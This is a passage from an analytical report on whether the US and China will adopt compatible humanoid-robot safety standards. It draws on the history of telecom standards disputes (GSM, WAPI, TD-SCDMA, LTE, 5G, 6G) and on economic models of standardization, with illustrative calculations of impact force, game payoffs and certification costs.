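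| Learned behavior | Benchmark method and performance figures | No specific humanoid requirement | No specific humanoid requirement | Different but jointly satisfiable |
| Identity and traceability | Permanent 29-character code | Ordinary serial number | Ordinary serial number | Different but jointly satisfiable |
| Emotional design | Mandatory ethics standard proposed | No robot standard | No specific humanoid requirement | Not yet written |

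No row in the table shows a contradiction, but four cover requirements that have not been written, including some on subjects where a contradiction could do the most damage. The emergency stop is the clearest example for physical safety. The science ministry's wording would allow a robot either to kneel under power or to cut its power, but a mandatory standard might allow only one.

The forecast of a split has gained the most support in cryptography. Cheung's prediction that Chinese humanoids would have to use domestic encryption is more credible now that the ministry has proposed a mandatory cryptography standard for them, though the standard could still accept foreign algorithms. Even if it excluded them, a company could probably load Chinese encryption on robots sold in China and American encryption on the rest. It would have to maintain two versions of its software, and perhaps of a security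 chip, but could use the same legs and balance controller in both.

### Could one robot meet both sets of contact rules?

Suppose the Ohio company's 70-kilogram humanoid walks into a warehouse worker's chest. The Chinese standard suggests a top speed of 0.5 meters per second near people. ISO's 2016 specification for robots that work beside people, which both countries adopted, instead limits force, to 280 newtons for a brief impact on the chest.

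ISO's method treats the chest as a spring with stiffness k between two moving masses. The peak force is

F = v√(μk), where μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂).

Here v is the speed at impact, m₁ is the robot's mass and m₂ is the mass of the body part it hits. The specification gives 40 kilograms for m₂ and 25,000 newtons per meter for k. With a 70-kilogram robot, μ is about 25.5 kilograms. At 0.5 meters per second, the force is about 400 newtons, above ISO's limit of 280. To stay within the limit, the robot would have to slow to 0.35 meters per second.

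This estimate is rough because ISO wrote the specification for robot arms, and a humanoid might bend or strike with an outstretched hand. ISO is also revising the thresholds. But if an American buyer applied the method, a robot moving at the top speed suggested in China could fail to meet its thresholds.

One robot could still meet both rules, because the Chinese figure is a maximum. The Chinese performance standard requires the robot to be able to walk at 1 meter per second, which it could do in an empty aisle, slowing to 0.35 meters per second when someone comes near. The company would lose some productivity, because crossing 10 meters of floor near people would take about 29 seconds instead of 20. Padding on the robot's torso might recover part of that time.

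Slowing down would do little to limit the harm if the robot fell on the worker. At 0.5 meters per second, a 70-kilogram robot has about 9 joules of energy from its forward motion, while a fall from standing releases about 580 joules.

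## What decided the telecom standards wars

Committees are still writing the robot standards most likely to conflict, so nobody can compare them yet. Past disputes over telecom standards give some idea of what makes countries settle on one standard or keep two. The four most relevant are those over second-generation mobile phones, Wi-Fi security, China's own third-generation phone system, and the Chinese equipment maker Huawei in 5G.

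### Europe chooses GSM and America lets the market choose

Mobile phones in the same area have to share the radio waves without interfering with each other. GSM, the European second-generation system, splits a radio channel into eight time slots, and each phone transmits only in its own slot. CDMA, which the American company Qualcomm developed, lets many phones transmit at once on a wider channel and gives each call a code that the receiver uses to separate it from the rest. A phone built for only one of these systems cannot use the other's network.

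In the early 1980s the United States had a single standard for analog phones. Most Western European countries had their own systems, so a phone often stopped working at the border. *Standards in wireless telephone networks* (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2003) describes how Europe then moved to a single standard while the United States moved to several. European telephone authorities set up a group in 1982 to design a common digital system, which became GSM, and a European directive required countries to reserve the same band of frequencies for it. In September 1987 network operators from 13 countries signed an agreement to deploy GSM. More than a million Europeans were using it by the end of 1993.

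The FCC had approved the American analog standard but declined to pick a digital one. It began auctioning new frequencies in December 1994 and let each buyer choose its technology. American operators ended up using four digital standards, including CDMA and GSM. When the first auction closed in March 1995, every country in Europe already had at least one GSM operator.

Europe gained phones that worked across the continent and a large market for identical equipment. By 2001 Western Europe had about three mobile subscriptions for every four people, while the United States had fewer than one for every two. The free choice of standards left Americans with overlapping networks and phones that often didn't work abroad, but it also gave them CDMA, a technology that Europe's rules had kept out. Gandal and colleagues note that CDMA networks offered more and better data services than GSM networks did.

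The split also did less harm than one might expect. An American with a CDMA phone could call anyone with a GSM phone because the operators had connected their networks. A phone's standard mattered only in places where no network of that type had coverage, and by 2003 three of the American systems covered nearly the whole country.

Third-generation phones prolonged the split. Both camps now used codes to separate calls, but Europe backed WCDMA. American and Korean operators preferred Qualcomm's CDMA2000, which was a fairly simple upgrade of their existing networks. The European standards body, ETSI, needed 71% of votes to approve a text and weighted each company's vote by its sales in Europe, which favored European manufacturers. Qualcomm, with no significant European sales, complained to regulators in Europe and the United States. The European Commission eventually allowed other third-generation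 systems, but by then most European operators wanted WCDMA.

Gandal and colleagues thought Europe might have made a very costly mistake. In January 2003, CDMA2000 had almost 32 million subscribers and WCDMA had only 160,000. But WCDMA later overtook CDMA2000, because GSM operators served most of the world's customers and moved to WCDMA as they upgraded.

The two families merged in the fourth generation. In 2007 Verizon Wireless, the largest American CDMA operator, chose LTE, the successor to WCDMA. Vodafone owned 45% of Verizon Wireless and ran GSM networks in Europe, so it had an interest in buying the same equipment for both. Qualcomm abandoned its competing design the following year. Verizon kept its CDMA network running for existing customers until the end of 2022, almost three decades after the first auction.

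This split began when two regulators made opposite choices. Neither side then had much reason to switch, since that would have meant scrapping equipment that worked. The split ended when operators had to replace their networks anyway.

### China's own Wi-Fi security

By 2001, researchers had shown how to break Wi-Fi's first encryption system. China argued that this weakness threatened its national security, according to eWeek. The IEEE, which writes the Wi-Fi standards, was already working on a replacement called 802.11i, but China decided not to wait for it.

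In May 2003 the Chinese government issued two standards that would make its own wireless security system, WAPI, compulsory from 1 December. WAPI and 802.11i both check who is joining a network and encrypt what they send, but they use different procedures and ciphers. A laptop that supported only one could not connect securely to an access point that supported only the other.

The bigger problem for foreign companies was that China kept the WAPI cipher secret. China disclosed it only to selected Chinese manufacturers, including Huawei and ZTE, according to Eastwood's introduction to a case study at an ANSI conference. A foreign company that wanted to sell Wi-Fi equipment in China would have to work with one of 11 Chinese companies, according to Ellinger (2006). Some of these were its competitors.

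Rollins, who directed trade policy at an American technology trade group, described what happened next. American companies spent the summer and fall of 2003 talking to Chinese engineers and officials. In November the Chinese government postponed the deadline to June 2004, but in December it published the list of required Chinese partners. In February 2004 the industry asked the Bush administration and congressional leaders to take a harder line, according to Mark (2004), in *Wi-Fi Leaders Want to Zap Beijing's WAPI*. In March the State Department, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative sent a joint letter to two Chinese vice premiers.

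The chip makers Intel and Broadcom also applied pressure, saying they would not develop equipment that complied with WAPI, according to eWeek's *China Delays Proprietary Wireless Encryption Protocol* (2004). On 21 April, after a day of talks in Washington, Vice Premier Wu Yi agreed to postpone the mandate indefinitely.

China next tried to make WAPI an international standard. It argued with the IEEE for more than a year over harmonizing the two systems, and in early 2006 members of ISO and the IEC voted on both. InformationWeek reported that 86% supported 802.11i and only 22% supported WAPI, and that many voters worried about the secrecy of the Chinese proposal. China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected* reported that WAPI received eight of 25 votes, or 32%. The two counts may include different groups of members, but in both WAPI fell far short of the two-thirds that a standard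 needs.

The Chinese group behind WAPI called the result unacceptable. It accused the IEEE of misleading members and said it had 49 pieces of evidence, according to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*. The Chinese delegation walked out of a June meeting that ISO held in the Czech Republic to hear the appeal, according to an Associated Press story cited in Route Fifty's *More WiFi* (2006).

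From 2009 Chinese regulators required phones with Wi-Fi to support WAPI as well, and foreign makers, including Apple, complied. By then the cipher was public, so a company could add WAPI without handing its plans to a Chinese partner. Outside China, the phones used ordinary Wi-Fi. In 2021 ISO adopted the once-secret cipher, now called SM4, into its international standard for encryption. This suggests that other countries had objected much more to the secrecy and the forced partnerships than to Chinese cryptography.

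### TD-SCDMA and the long wait for 3G

China's next attempt, a third-generation mobile standard called TD-SCDMA, was much larger. A Chinese state research academy and its affiliate Datang developed it with the German company Siemens. Most third-generation networks used separate frequency bands for signals to and from the phone, but TD-SCDMA used a single band and switched direction many times a second. This suits mobile data, because an operator can give more time to downloads than to uploads. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms, accepted TD-SCDMA as a third-generation standard alongside WCDMA and CDMA2000, according to *3G in China*.

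TD-SCDMA did not free Chinese companies from foreign patent claims, although that article presented the absence of patent fights as one of its virtues. Chinese companies paid foreign patent holders for every phone they made to other standards, so they stood to save money with a Chinese standard. But in November 2005 the head of Qualcomm's Chinese business said the company "definitely" had essential patents in TD-SCDMA and intended to collect royalties, according to InformationWeek's *Qualcomm Repeats China 3G Ownership Claim*. USCC's *The Rise of China in Technology Standards*, a study for the congressional commission on China, found that foreign companies held most of the patents in the standard.

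The technology was also late. RCR Wireless News reported that the chips in TD-SCDMA phones had done badly in tests, which left officials to choose between giving up on the standard and delaying 3G again. They chose to delay, and China did not license 3G networks until January 2009, more than seven years after a Japanese operator had launched WCDMA.

Even then, the government assigned TD-SCDMA only to China Mobile, the country's largest operator, and gave WCDMA and CDMA2000 to the two smaller ones. Despite its size, China Mobile had the smallest choice of phones, because foreign makers had little reason to design for a system that no other major operator used. Apple sold iPhones through the WCDMA operator from 2009 but did not sell them through China Mobile until January 2014.

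State backing was enough to build a national network, but not to make the standard attractive abroad. The USCC study concluded that China's unique standards had generally failed in the market, though it also described them as a useful trade tool. Even a poor alternative lets a Chinese company bargain harder over royalties on foreign technology.

### How LTE absorbed the Chinese system

China could rejoin the common standard in the fourth generation, mainly through 3GPP, a partnership that European, Japanese, Korean and American standards organizations founded in 1998 and a Chinese one soon joined. Companies join through one of these organizations, send engineers to 3GPP's working groups and usually decide by consensus. If they have to vote, a proposal needs 71% of the vote. 3GPP then submits its specifications to the ITU for approval as part of each new generation.

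3GPP designed LTE to work with either paired bands or a single band. In 2007 it had two competing designs for the single-band version, including a Chinese one that could easily share frequencies with TD-SCDMA networks. Its members merged the two into a design that was based largely on the Chinese one and became known as TD-LTE. The paired-band and single-band versions of LTE have so much in common that a single chip can handle both.

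Even after this, China delayed TD-LTE licenses for its own operators. According to Fierce Network's *China holding off TD-LTE licenses for up to three years*, the government first wanted to increase the number of TD-SCDMA base stations from 220,000 to 400,000, because it planned to upgrade them to TD-LTE later. It issued the licenses in December 2013. Operators in India, Japan and the United States also used TD-LTE, mainly because they owned single frequency bands that the paired version couldn't use.

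China therefore got much of what it had wanted from TD-SCDMA, but only after its engineers put the idea behind it into a standard that everyone else was going to use. Foreign companies gave up little in return, and they could sell the same LTE chips in China as elsewhere, which had not been possible with TD-SCDMA.

### One 5G standard and many bans on Huawei

By the time 3GPP designed 5G, Huawei was among its most important contributors. In 2016, engineers had a serious argument over error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair data damaged by interference. Huawei favored polar codes, while Qualcomm and others preferred LDPC codes. At a meeting in Nevada that November, 3GPP chose LDPC codes for users' data and polar codes for the signals that control the connection. Every 5G phone therefore used both sides' technology, whichever country it was made for.

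Meanwhile, governments were barring Huawei's equipment from their networks, arguing that Beijing could use it to spy or to shut a network down. Australia did so in 2018. Britain ordered its operators in 2020 to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, and in 2022 the FCC stopped authorizing new Huawei equipment. China did not formally ban Western suppliers, but after Sweden excluded Huawei, the Swedish company Ericsson's share of China Mobile's main 5G contracts fell from about 11% to about 2%.

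None of this changed the 5G specifications, and the common standard made the bans easier to carry out. When a British operator replaces a Huawei base station with one from Ericsson or Nokia, its customers can keep their phones. Replacing equipment is still expensive, and Congress has set aside almost $5 billion to help smaller American operators remove what they bought from Huawei and ZTE. But replacement would have cost far more if Huawei's base stations had worked only with Huawei's phones.

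### How export rules pushed American engineers out of meetings

The United States nearly damaged the common standard by accident. On 16 May 2019 the Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that Americans need a license to supply. The requirement covers technical information as well as goods, so an American engineer who explained an unpublished design at a standards meeting with a Huawei employee present could have been exporting it illegally.

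The Commerce Department addressed part of the problem within days by issuing a temporary license for work on 5G standards. In June 2020 it replaced the license with a permanent rule, but the rule covered only Huawei and its affiliates and only certain low-level information. Other Chinese companies on the Entity List attended the same committees. According to Commerce's account in the Federal Register (2024), American companies were unsure what they could say, and some stopped sharing information altogether. One organization expected its lawyers to forbid it from joining any meeting that a listed company might attend. Standards bodies also began to see the United States as a poor place to meet.

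Export controls were supposed to weaken Huawei, but in the committees they were silencing its American competitors. Commerce widened the exemption twice more.

| Date | Whose presence the exemption covered | What Americans could share |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Information needed for 5G standards, under a temporary license |
| June 2020 | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Certain low-level technical information |
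| September 2022 | Organizations on the Entity List under its main provision | The same kind of information, plus some encryption technology and software |
| July 2024 | Everyone restricted under the lists and the end-use rules | The same as in 2022, now outside the export regulations altogether |

The 2022 version still left a gap because the Commerce Department had listed more than 400 organizations under other provisions since June 2020. In 2024 the department concluded that losing American influence over standards was a much greater danger to national security than letting listed companies hear low-level technical information. *Department of Commerce Announces Major Update to U.S. Leadership in Global Standards* (2024), from its export control office, BIS, presented the change as a way to strengthen American leadership.

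The exemption in the 2024 rule would also cover robotics committees. It applies to any document that sets rules or technical characteristics for products, and to procedures for testing whether products conform, as long as the standard is published or intended for publication. ISO sells its standards, but Commerce counts a text as published if any interested person may buy it. The department also deleted a phrase that had limited the exemption to voluntary standards. An American engineer could therefore comment on one of China's planned mandatory standards for humanoids if China intends to publish it.

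Suppose the Ohio company wants to show ISO's working group on balancing robots how its humanoid kneels when someone presses the stop button, and one of the group's Chinese experts works for a listed company. The Ohio engineers could share their measurements and explain the method if the information falls in the low-control categories, as most information about an ordinary warehouse robot probably does. They would have to be more careful with information about advanced AI chips or robots that can withstand strong radiation. The ISO draft doesn't cover nuclear plants, so the group should seldom need to discuss radiation.

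The exemption covers technology and software but not machines. If a company sent a prototype to a Chinese laboratory to compare the two countries' fall tests, the usual export rules would apply. Commerce could also narrow the exemption later. For robots, the bigger risk is probably a repeat of 2019, when companies stayed silent because they did not know what the law allowed.

### Where 6G stands

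Talk of a split has returned with 6G, which operators expect to launch around 2030. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, thought two blocs, one around the United States and the other around China, were more likely than complete fragmentation. *6G split talk underlines risky work of standards-setting* (Schindler, 2024) reported that by late 2024 some analysts were describing rival 6G technologies as an obvious problem that people at 3GPP were avoiding. A Chinese vice minister of industry had just called for "a unified global 6G standard".

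In July 2026 the United States and 24 other governments, including Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, issued the *Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security* (NTIA, 2026). NTIA is the Commerce Department's telecom policy agency. The governments want "like-minded nations" to shape 6G, and China is not among them. They plan to share supply chain information, look for funding and coordinate their work in standards bodies.

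The coalition is more a part of the existing standards system than an alternative to it. Its text promises to avoid duplicating industry-run bodies and leaves each government free to take its own position in them. IEEE ComSoc's *How NTIA “Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security” might influence* (2026) notes that the alliance writes no specifications, which remain the job of 3GPP and the ITU. ATIS, the American partner in 3GPP, welcomed the initiative and its continued reliance on global standards bodies.

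Chinese state media took it as an attempt at containment. In *Competition in the age of 6G*, published in Beijing Review, Lan (2026) argued that similar pressure had failed to stop China in 5G, that no small coalition could dictate a global standard, and that fragmentation would raise costs and slow innovation. The American case for working with allies rests on much the same economics. Paul Dabbar, a senior Commerce official, called in October for coordination on 6G equipment, and shared standards could help American and allied suppliers reach a larger market, according to Keith (2026), in *Commerce Official Dabbar Says Allies Must Coordinate on 6G Equipment*.

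Engineers have kept working together in the meantime. At a June 2026 meeting in Singapore, 3GPP agreed on a timetable to write the 6G specifications between March 2027 and the end of 2028 and release them in early 2029. Ericsson's *6G standardization timeline, key milestones, and RAN decisions* reports that members have also settled several choices that are hard to reverse once companies start designing chips. These include the form of the radio signal, the maximum channel width and the error-correcting codes, which 6G will largely take over from 5G. Qualcomm works closely with two Chinese state research academies to keep a single global standard, according to Fierce Network's *Qualcomm keeps China in its 6G sights*. 3GPP scheduled working group meetings in China for May 2026 and a plenary in Boston for December.

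Tomás (2026), in *6G standards face fragmentation risk amid spectrum and AI disputes, Téral says*, reported an analyst's warning about remaining disputes over frequencies and network architecture. Frequencies are the more familiar problem. China has set aside the upper part of the 6-gigahertz band for mobile networks, while the United States opened the whole band to Wi-Fi. A phone that works in both countries will need to handle more bands, which adds cost, but phone makers have dealt with such differences for decades without needing two standards.

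A separate Chinese 6G standard seems unlikely as of December 2026, but the specifications do not exist yet, and governments will probably treat 6G equipment much as they treated Huawei's.

### What pulled the standards together and what pushed them apart

Demand for roaming was the main reason Europe united behind one digital standard. Drivers and business travelers regularly crossed borders, and their analog phones often didn't work abroad. Americans had one analog system across the continent, so fewer of them had this problem, and the FCC could let operators choose their own digital standards. Roaming creates pressure for a common standard only if customers take the product across a border.

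Scale became more important with each generation. The cost of designing a phone chip, like the cost of designing a separate safety system for robots, is largely fixed, so the cost per phone falls as a company sells more phones. In the 1990s the American market was large enough to support several systems. By the fourth generation, chips and networks had become so expensive to develop that even the largest CDMA operator and the Chinese government preferred to join LTE, although no worldwide mandate required it.

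Patents gave China a reason to back a separate standard in 3G and a shared one in 5G. A standard-essential patent is one that anyone who implements the standard must use, so its owner can charge every manufacturer. China backed TD-SCDMA partly to avoid these charges. Once Chinese companies held many essential patents in 5G, they had a reason to want every country to use it, including those that banned their equipment. Huawei could no longer expect to sell base stations to Verizon, but it sued the company in 2020 for payment for its patented inventions, and the two settled in 2021.

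A neutral forum helped only when it let the two sides bargain early. In the WAPI vote, countries had to judge two finished systems, so one side was bound to lose, and the losing delegation eventually walked out. 3GPP merged the designs for TD-LTE while LTE was still a draft, and it divided the error-correcting codes in 5G between the two sides. The ITU was also neutral, but it accepted three incompatible third-generation systems and left the market to choose among them.

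Government mandates had mixed results. Europe mandated GSM after operators had already agreed to build it, and the mandate succeeded. China's mandate for WAPI failed when chip makers refused to build it. China's government could also force a state-owned operator to build a TD-SCDMA network, but it could not force foreign companies to make phones for it. South Korea's government required CDMA in the 1990s, which gave Qualcomm's system a second market. A mandate can therefore give a region a single standard that differs from those used elsewhere.

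Security distrust affected encryption and equipment but not the radio standards. China wrote its own encryption for Wi-Fi because it distrusted the existing encryption. Western governments removed Huawei's base stations over similar concerns, but operators in those countries kept using a 5G standard that Huawei had helped to write.

### Where the explanations differ

Economists disagree about how much the GSM mandate achieved. Many people credit it with Europe's early lead in mobile phones and regard the American approach as a failure, but Gandal and colleagues were not convinced. Europe might have led even with several standards, because it started sooner and its callers paid for calls to mobile phones. Americans usually paid to receive such calls, which gave many of them a reason to leave their phones switched off.

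Economic theory only partly explains the outcome. In theory, once one standard gets far enough ahead, customers and manufacturers should all "tip" toward it, yet CDMA grew into a major competitor despite GSM's lead of several years. Gandal and colleagues suggest that connected networks may explain this, since customers could join the smaller system and still call everyone on the larger one. They also compare phones with high-definition television, where Japan and Europe committed early and the United States got a better design by letting companies compete first. Supporters of the mandate could reply that a slightly worse phone standard in 1991 was worth more than a better one several years later. Both arguments depend on what would have happened otherwise, which no one can observe.

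WAPI's failure has at least three explanations. American officials could credit their diplomacy and the chip makers their boycott, while the Chinese group behind the standard blamed a conspiracy by Intel and the IEEE. The diplomacy and the boycott both came to a head in the spring of 2004, so it is hard to say which mattered more. The 2006 vote is better evidence, because most members rejected WAPI almost two years after China had suspended the mandate. Lobbying may have influenced some of them, but secrecy is enough to explain the result, since few countries would adopt a security system whose cipher they had been unable to examine until shortly before the vote.

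TD-SCDMA is the hardest case to judge. It did badly as a product, and the USCC study treats it as one of several market failures. China Economic Review's *4G laying the groundwork* describes it instead as preparation for TD-LTE, and China's later strength in 5G makes that view more persuasive. Chinese engineers learned how to design a complete phone system, and the existing network gave China Mobile a strong reason to push for a compatible version of LTE. But China also had the world's largest mobile market and two fast-growing equipment makers, Huawei and ZTE. With these, it might have gained the same influence in 3GPP by adopting WCDMA in 2001, and its customers would not have had to wait until 2009 for 3G.

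## Whether robot makers have the same reasons to agree

Telecom companies kept returning to common standards mainly because a phone that uses its own radio standard doesn't work on anyone else's network. Robot makers lack this reason to agree, because a humanoid can kneel safely when someone presses its stop button even if no other robot stops that way.

*The Economics of Standardization* (Swann, 2010), a report for the British government, separated standards by purpose and traced how each kind affects the economy. Compatibility standards create network effects, so a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it or products that work with it. Health and safety standards mainly affect trust and risk. They let a buyer or regulator rely on a machine even if it doesn't communicate with any other machine.

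### Where robots do have network effects

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, described three sources of network effects. A telephone is more useful when more people have one, a popular computer attracts more software, and a popular car is easier to service. Some parts of embodied AI have similar effects:

- Fleet control: a warehouse with robots from several makers needs one program to assign jobs and keep the aisles clear, and that program is more useful if every robot accepts its commands. German industry groups wrote a protocol for this, VDA 5050, for driverless carts.
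- Data formats: a company can train its robots on other companies' recordings if everyone labels them the same way.
- Components: if any supplier's hand fits any robot's wrist, suppliers can sell more hands and owners can find spares more easily. Katz and Shapiro noted that foreign carmakers at first sold fewer cars because buyers knew their service networks were thin.
- Software: a developer who writes a program for folding towels would rather write it for an operating system that runs on 50,000 robots than for one that runs on 500.

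This list does not include balancing, stopping or limiting grip force. The Ohio company's humanoid does not become safer in a warehouse when a factory in Shenzhen buys one that stops the same way.

The two kinds of standard overlap in places. In a fire, a fleet controller might need to halt every robot in an aisle at once. They would all have to recognize the same command, though each could stop in its own way. China's industry ministry is also planning both kinds together in a draft guideline on humanoids, which Xinhua reports covers platforms, testing methods and safety governance in a single system. A customer who wanted the Chinese platform might end up with Chinese safety rules as well, although a maker could still use a Chinese data format in a robot certified to an ISO safety standard.

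Some companies prefer to stay incompatible even where network effects are strong. In Katz and Shapiro's model, firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society, because it would let smaller rivals share their advantage. Small firms tend to favor it. This would make AgiBot and Unitree less eager than their American rivals to adopt a common fleet protocol, unless the Chinese government pushed them to.

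### What a buyer gets from a safety standard

A warehouse owner can see how fast a humanoid carries boxes, but not whether it will fall on someone once in a million hours or once in ten thousand. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a similar problem with used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling them. A careful robot maker could similarly lose business to a careless one whose robots look the same and cost less.

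A minimum safety standard can help, because the buyer only has to check for a certificate. Leland showed in 1979 that minimum quality standards improve welfare in some markets of this kind. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, found that such standards may or may not improve welfare, and that hidden quality alone does not justify them. The case for a standard is stronger for humanoids than for used cars, because a robot can injure a worker who had no say in buying it.

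None of this requires two countries to use the same standard, since buyers in each could trust their own country's certificate. But a shared standard has some advantages. *Rational Incompatibility with International Product Standards* points out that food safety standards can have a kind of network effect, because people take wide acceptance of a product as a sign that it is safe. Robot buyers might do the same, and they would have better reason to if companies shared accident records. With ten thousand robots certified to one standard, companies would discover a badly written clause sooner than with one thousand. IEEE (2025) also warned that conflicting requirements from different standards organizations could slow the adoption of humanoids and erode public trust.

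These benefits are much smaller than those of a common phone standard, because a buyer needs foreign accident records far less than a caller needs a network.

### A game with two good outcomes

Economists often model the choice of a standard as a game in which both players want to agree but each prefers its own version. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) assigns each player a payoff B for going its own way, a larger payoff C for agreeing, and a bonus D if they agree on the version it prefers.

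Suppose the United States and China must each choose between an American and a Chinese safety text for humanoids, and that B is 4, C is 8 and D is 3. These numbers are invented, and only their order matters. If each country adopted the other's text, both would get nothing.

| | China adopts the American text | China adopts the Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **US adopts the American text** | US 11, China 8 | US 4, China 4 |
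| **US adopts the Chinese text** | US 0, China 0 | US 8, China 11 |

Each country would rather accept the other's text, for a payoff of 8, than end up with separate standards, for a payoff of 4. But each also has a reason to hold out, because the other might give way. If both hold out, they end up with separate standards.

The political scientist Stephen Krasner studied disputes of this kind over radio frequencies and telecoms in *Global Communications and National Power*. All the countries would have been worse off without common rules, but many different sets of rules would have served them, and the choice among them depended mostly on relative bargaining power. In the robot game, a country's bargaining power depends on how well it would do alone. China's makers sell far more humanoids, so its payoff from a separate standard might be closer to 6 than 4, and it could hold out longer. ISO's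 voting rules offset some of that advantage because each national body has one vote.

A committee also gives the two sides a way to avoid holding out forever. In a 1988 model by Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, which Farrell and Simcoe summarize, committees reach agreement more often than open competition between standards, but competition picks a winner faster. Committees can also start before companies commit to a design. Simcoe found that delays in setting internet standards grew as the internet became commercial. ISO began work on balancing robots in July 2025, when few companies had many robots in the field, but the advantage of starting early shrinks as companies ship more robots.

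The gap between 8 and 4 is probably too wide for safety standards. An early GSM phone could not use a CDMA network, but a robot that slows to 0.35 meters per second near people also meets a limit of 0.5. When one robot can meet both standards, separate standards cost little more than a shared one. The gap is widest where a robot cannot meet both, for example if one standard requires it to kneel under power and the other requires it to cut power immediately.

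### How closing a market changes the game

Robot makers would gain from shared standards partly because they could sell one design in both countries. The FCC's refusal to authorize new foreign-made robots removes most of that gain for Chinese makers. Chen (2026) reported that they were assessing the damage within days (*FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports*).

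Suppose that closing the market cuts the payoff for agreeing, C, from 8 to 5, while separate standards are still worth 4. A country that accepts the other's text then gains only 1 instead of 4. Suppose also that giving way lowers a country's payoff by 2, because companies have to redesign a safety system or officials face criticism at home. Giving way would still be worthwhile with the market open, since 8 − 2 = 6 is more than 4, but with the market closed it yields only 5 − 2 = 3, so both countries do better by keeping their own standards.

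The model treats the loss as equal, but China has not banned American robots. American makers may still suffer from their own government's rule. *8 Experts Weigh In On The FCC Foreign Robot Ban* (Koetsier, 2026) cites a forecast from the research firm IDC that the number of humanoids sold in the United States could be 41% lower by 2027. OpenMind, a robot software company, thinks the price of a $50,000 robot could rise to $150,000. The heads of American robotics companies disagreed about the ban. Gavin Kenneally of Ghost Robotics considered it crucial, while Samuel Reeves of FORT Robotics thought it was too broad and needlessly hard on allies.

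By closing the American market, the ban makes a split in safety requirements more likely but not certain. Companies from both countries still have some reasons to agree, because they want to sell robots elsewhere and many buy parts from the same suppliers.

### What a second standard costs a maker

Companies care about separate standards mainly because each one adds a fixed cost. In *Harmonization. . . What Else?*, Maggi and Mrazova model trade with such costs and find that countries can end up with the same standards without signing an agreement, though those standards may be inefficient.

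Public figures on the cost of certifying a humanoid are scarce. One guide for robot developers suggests budgeting $50,000 to $200,000 and three to six months for certification. Designing a different safety system costs much more, since it can involve new motors, sensors and software.

Suppose again that a second safety system costs $5 million, and that a maker earns $4,000 on each exported robot before paying for that system. Both figures are invented.

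| | 1,000 robots exported | 100,000 robots exported |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the second safety system per robot | $5,000 | $50 |
| Export profit with two standards | Loss of $1 million | $395 million |
| Export profit with one shared standard | $4 million | $400 million |
| Export profit if the shared standard requires an extra $200 part | $3.8 million | $380 million |

The maker breaks even on the second standard at 1,250 robots. A company that expects to export only 1,000 would leave the foreign market unless the two countries agreed on a standard. It would gain from a shared standard even if that standard required an extra part.

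A company that exports 100,000 robots can easily afford to meet two standards. Having to meet only one would save it $5 million, or $50 per robot, so it would reject a shared standard that added more than $50 to the cost of each robot. A shared standard that added $200 per robot, for example, would cost it $20 million. The company's limit would be below $50 if the robots it sells at home also needed the added parts. So the largest exporters, which have the most influence on a standard, may have the least need for a common one.

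No company exports humanoids on that scale yet. Most makers are much closer to the first column and should want a shared standard, though their interest in one may weaken as they grow.

The fixed cost of meeting a second standard matters as much as the number of robots sold. If the standard required only $200,000 of tests on an unchanged robot, the maker would break even at 50 robots, and few makers would leave a market over it. But if each country required its own evidence from millions of hours of operation, and new evidence whenever the maker retrained the balance controller, the cost could far exceed $5 million and would recur. Agreement on how to test learned controllers could therefore save makers more than agreement on a walking speed.

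Evidence from other industries suggests that national safety rules can keep imports out. In the studies that Swann reviewed, countries that used international standards tended to export and import more. National standards tended to help a country's exports but had mixed effects on its imports. Food safety standards were more likely to block imports, especially from developing countries.

### American makers disagree about strictness

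American robot makers disagree about safety standards, though the payoff table treats the United States as a single player. Rocket Drew of The Information reported, in *Robot Makers Wrestle With How to Safely Pull the Plug on Humanoids*, that work on standards for industrial humanoids had exposed a rift over how strict the standards should be. Much of the argument takes place at quarterly meetings of A3, the American robotics trade association, according to FutureParty's *Humanoid Robots Get Kill Switches*, a newsletter summary of Drew's report. One camp wants to put safety first, while the other worries that heavy rules could stifle innovation.

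A strict rule on falls would affect some companies more than others. Suppose a committee limited the energy that a falling robot could release to 300 joules, another invented figure. A robot 1.3 meters tall weighing 35 kilograms releases about 220 joules when it topples, so its maker would not have to change it. The Ohio company's 70-kilogram humanoid releases about 580, so the company would have to make it much lighter or prove that it reliably kneels before it falls. The company might prefer a looser rule that only required people to stay a few meters away. A Chinese maker of heavy warehouse robots would have the same preference, and an American maker of small robots might support the committee's limit.

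Some of the companies that the rules would affect also help write them. Tech Briefs reported that the leaders of the American delegation on ISO 25785-1, the draft standard for balancing robots, include Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics and Kevin Reese of Agility Robotics, who is the project leader. A rule that required crouching would suit Agility, whose humanoid already crouches, though that doesn't make it a bad rule. Agility's *Built for the Real World* argues that a consensus standard is better than each company's private practices because it draws on experience from across the industry. Agility is also helping to write R15.108, an American technical report on balancing robots.

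Economic theory gives conflicting predictions about how strict standards will be when producers influence them. Leland expected an industry that sets its own minimum standards to set them too high, which would keep competitors out. Maggi and Ossa (2023), in *The Political Economy of International Regulatory Cooperation*, predicted that governments would agree on product standards that are too lax if producers' lobbies are strong enough, because producers in different countries tend to have the same interests. For humanoids, the result may depend on whether the most influential makers can already pass a strict test. If they can, a strict rule hurts their rivals. If nobody can, American and Chinese makers have a common interest in a weak rule, and a shared standard would be bad for safety.

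Commercial pressure may also affect safety decisions inside companies. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns and had dismissed several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly. Figure denies the allegations and says it fired him for poor performance, according to Deccan Herald.

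These divisions make a clean split between the two countries somewhat less likely, because an American company that loses an argument at A3 can look for allies among foreign experts at ISO, including Chinese ones.

### Suppliers, patents, insurers and courts

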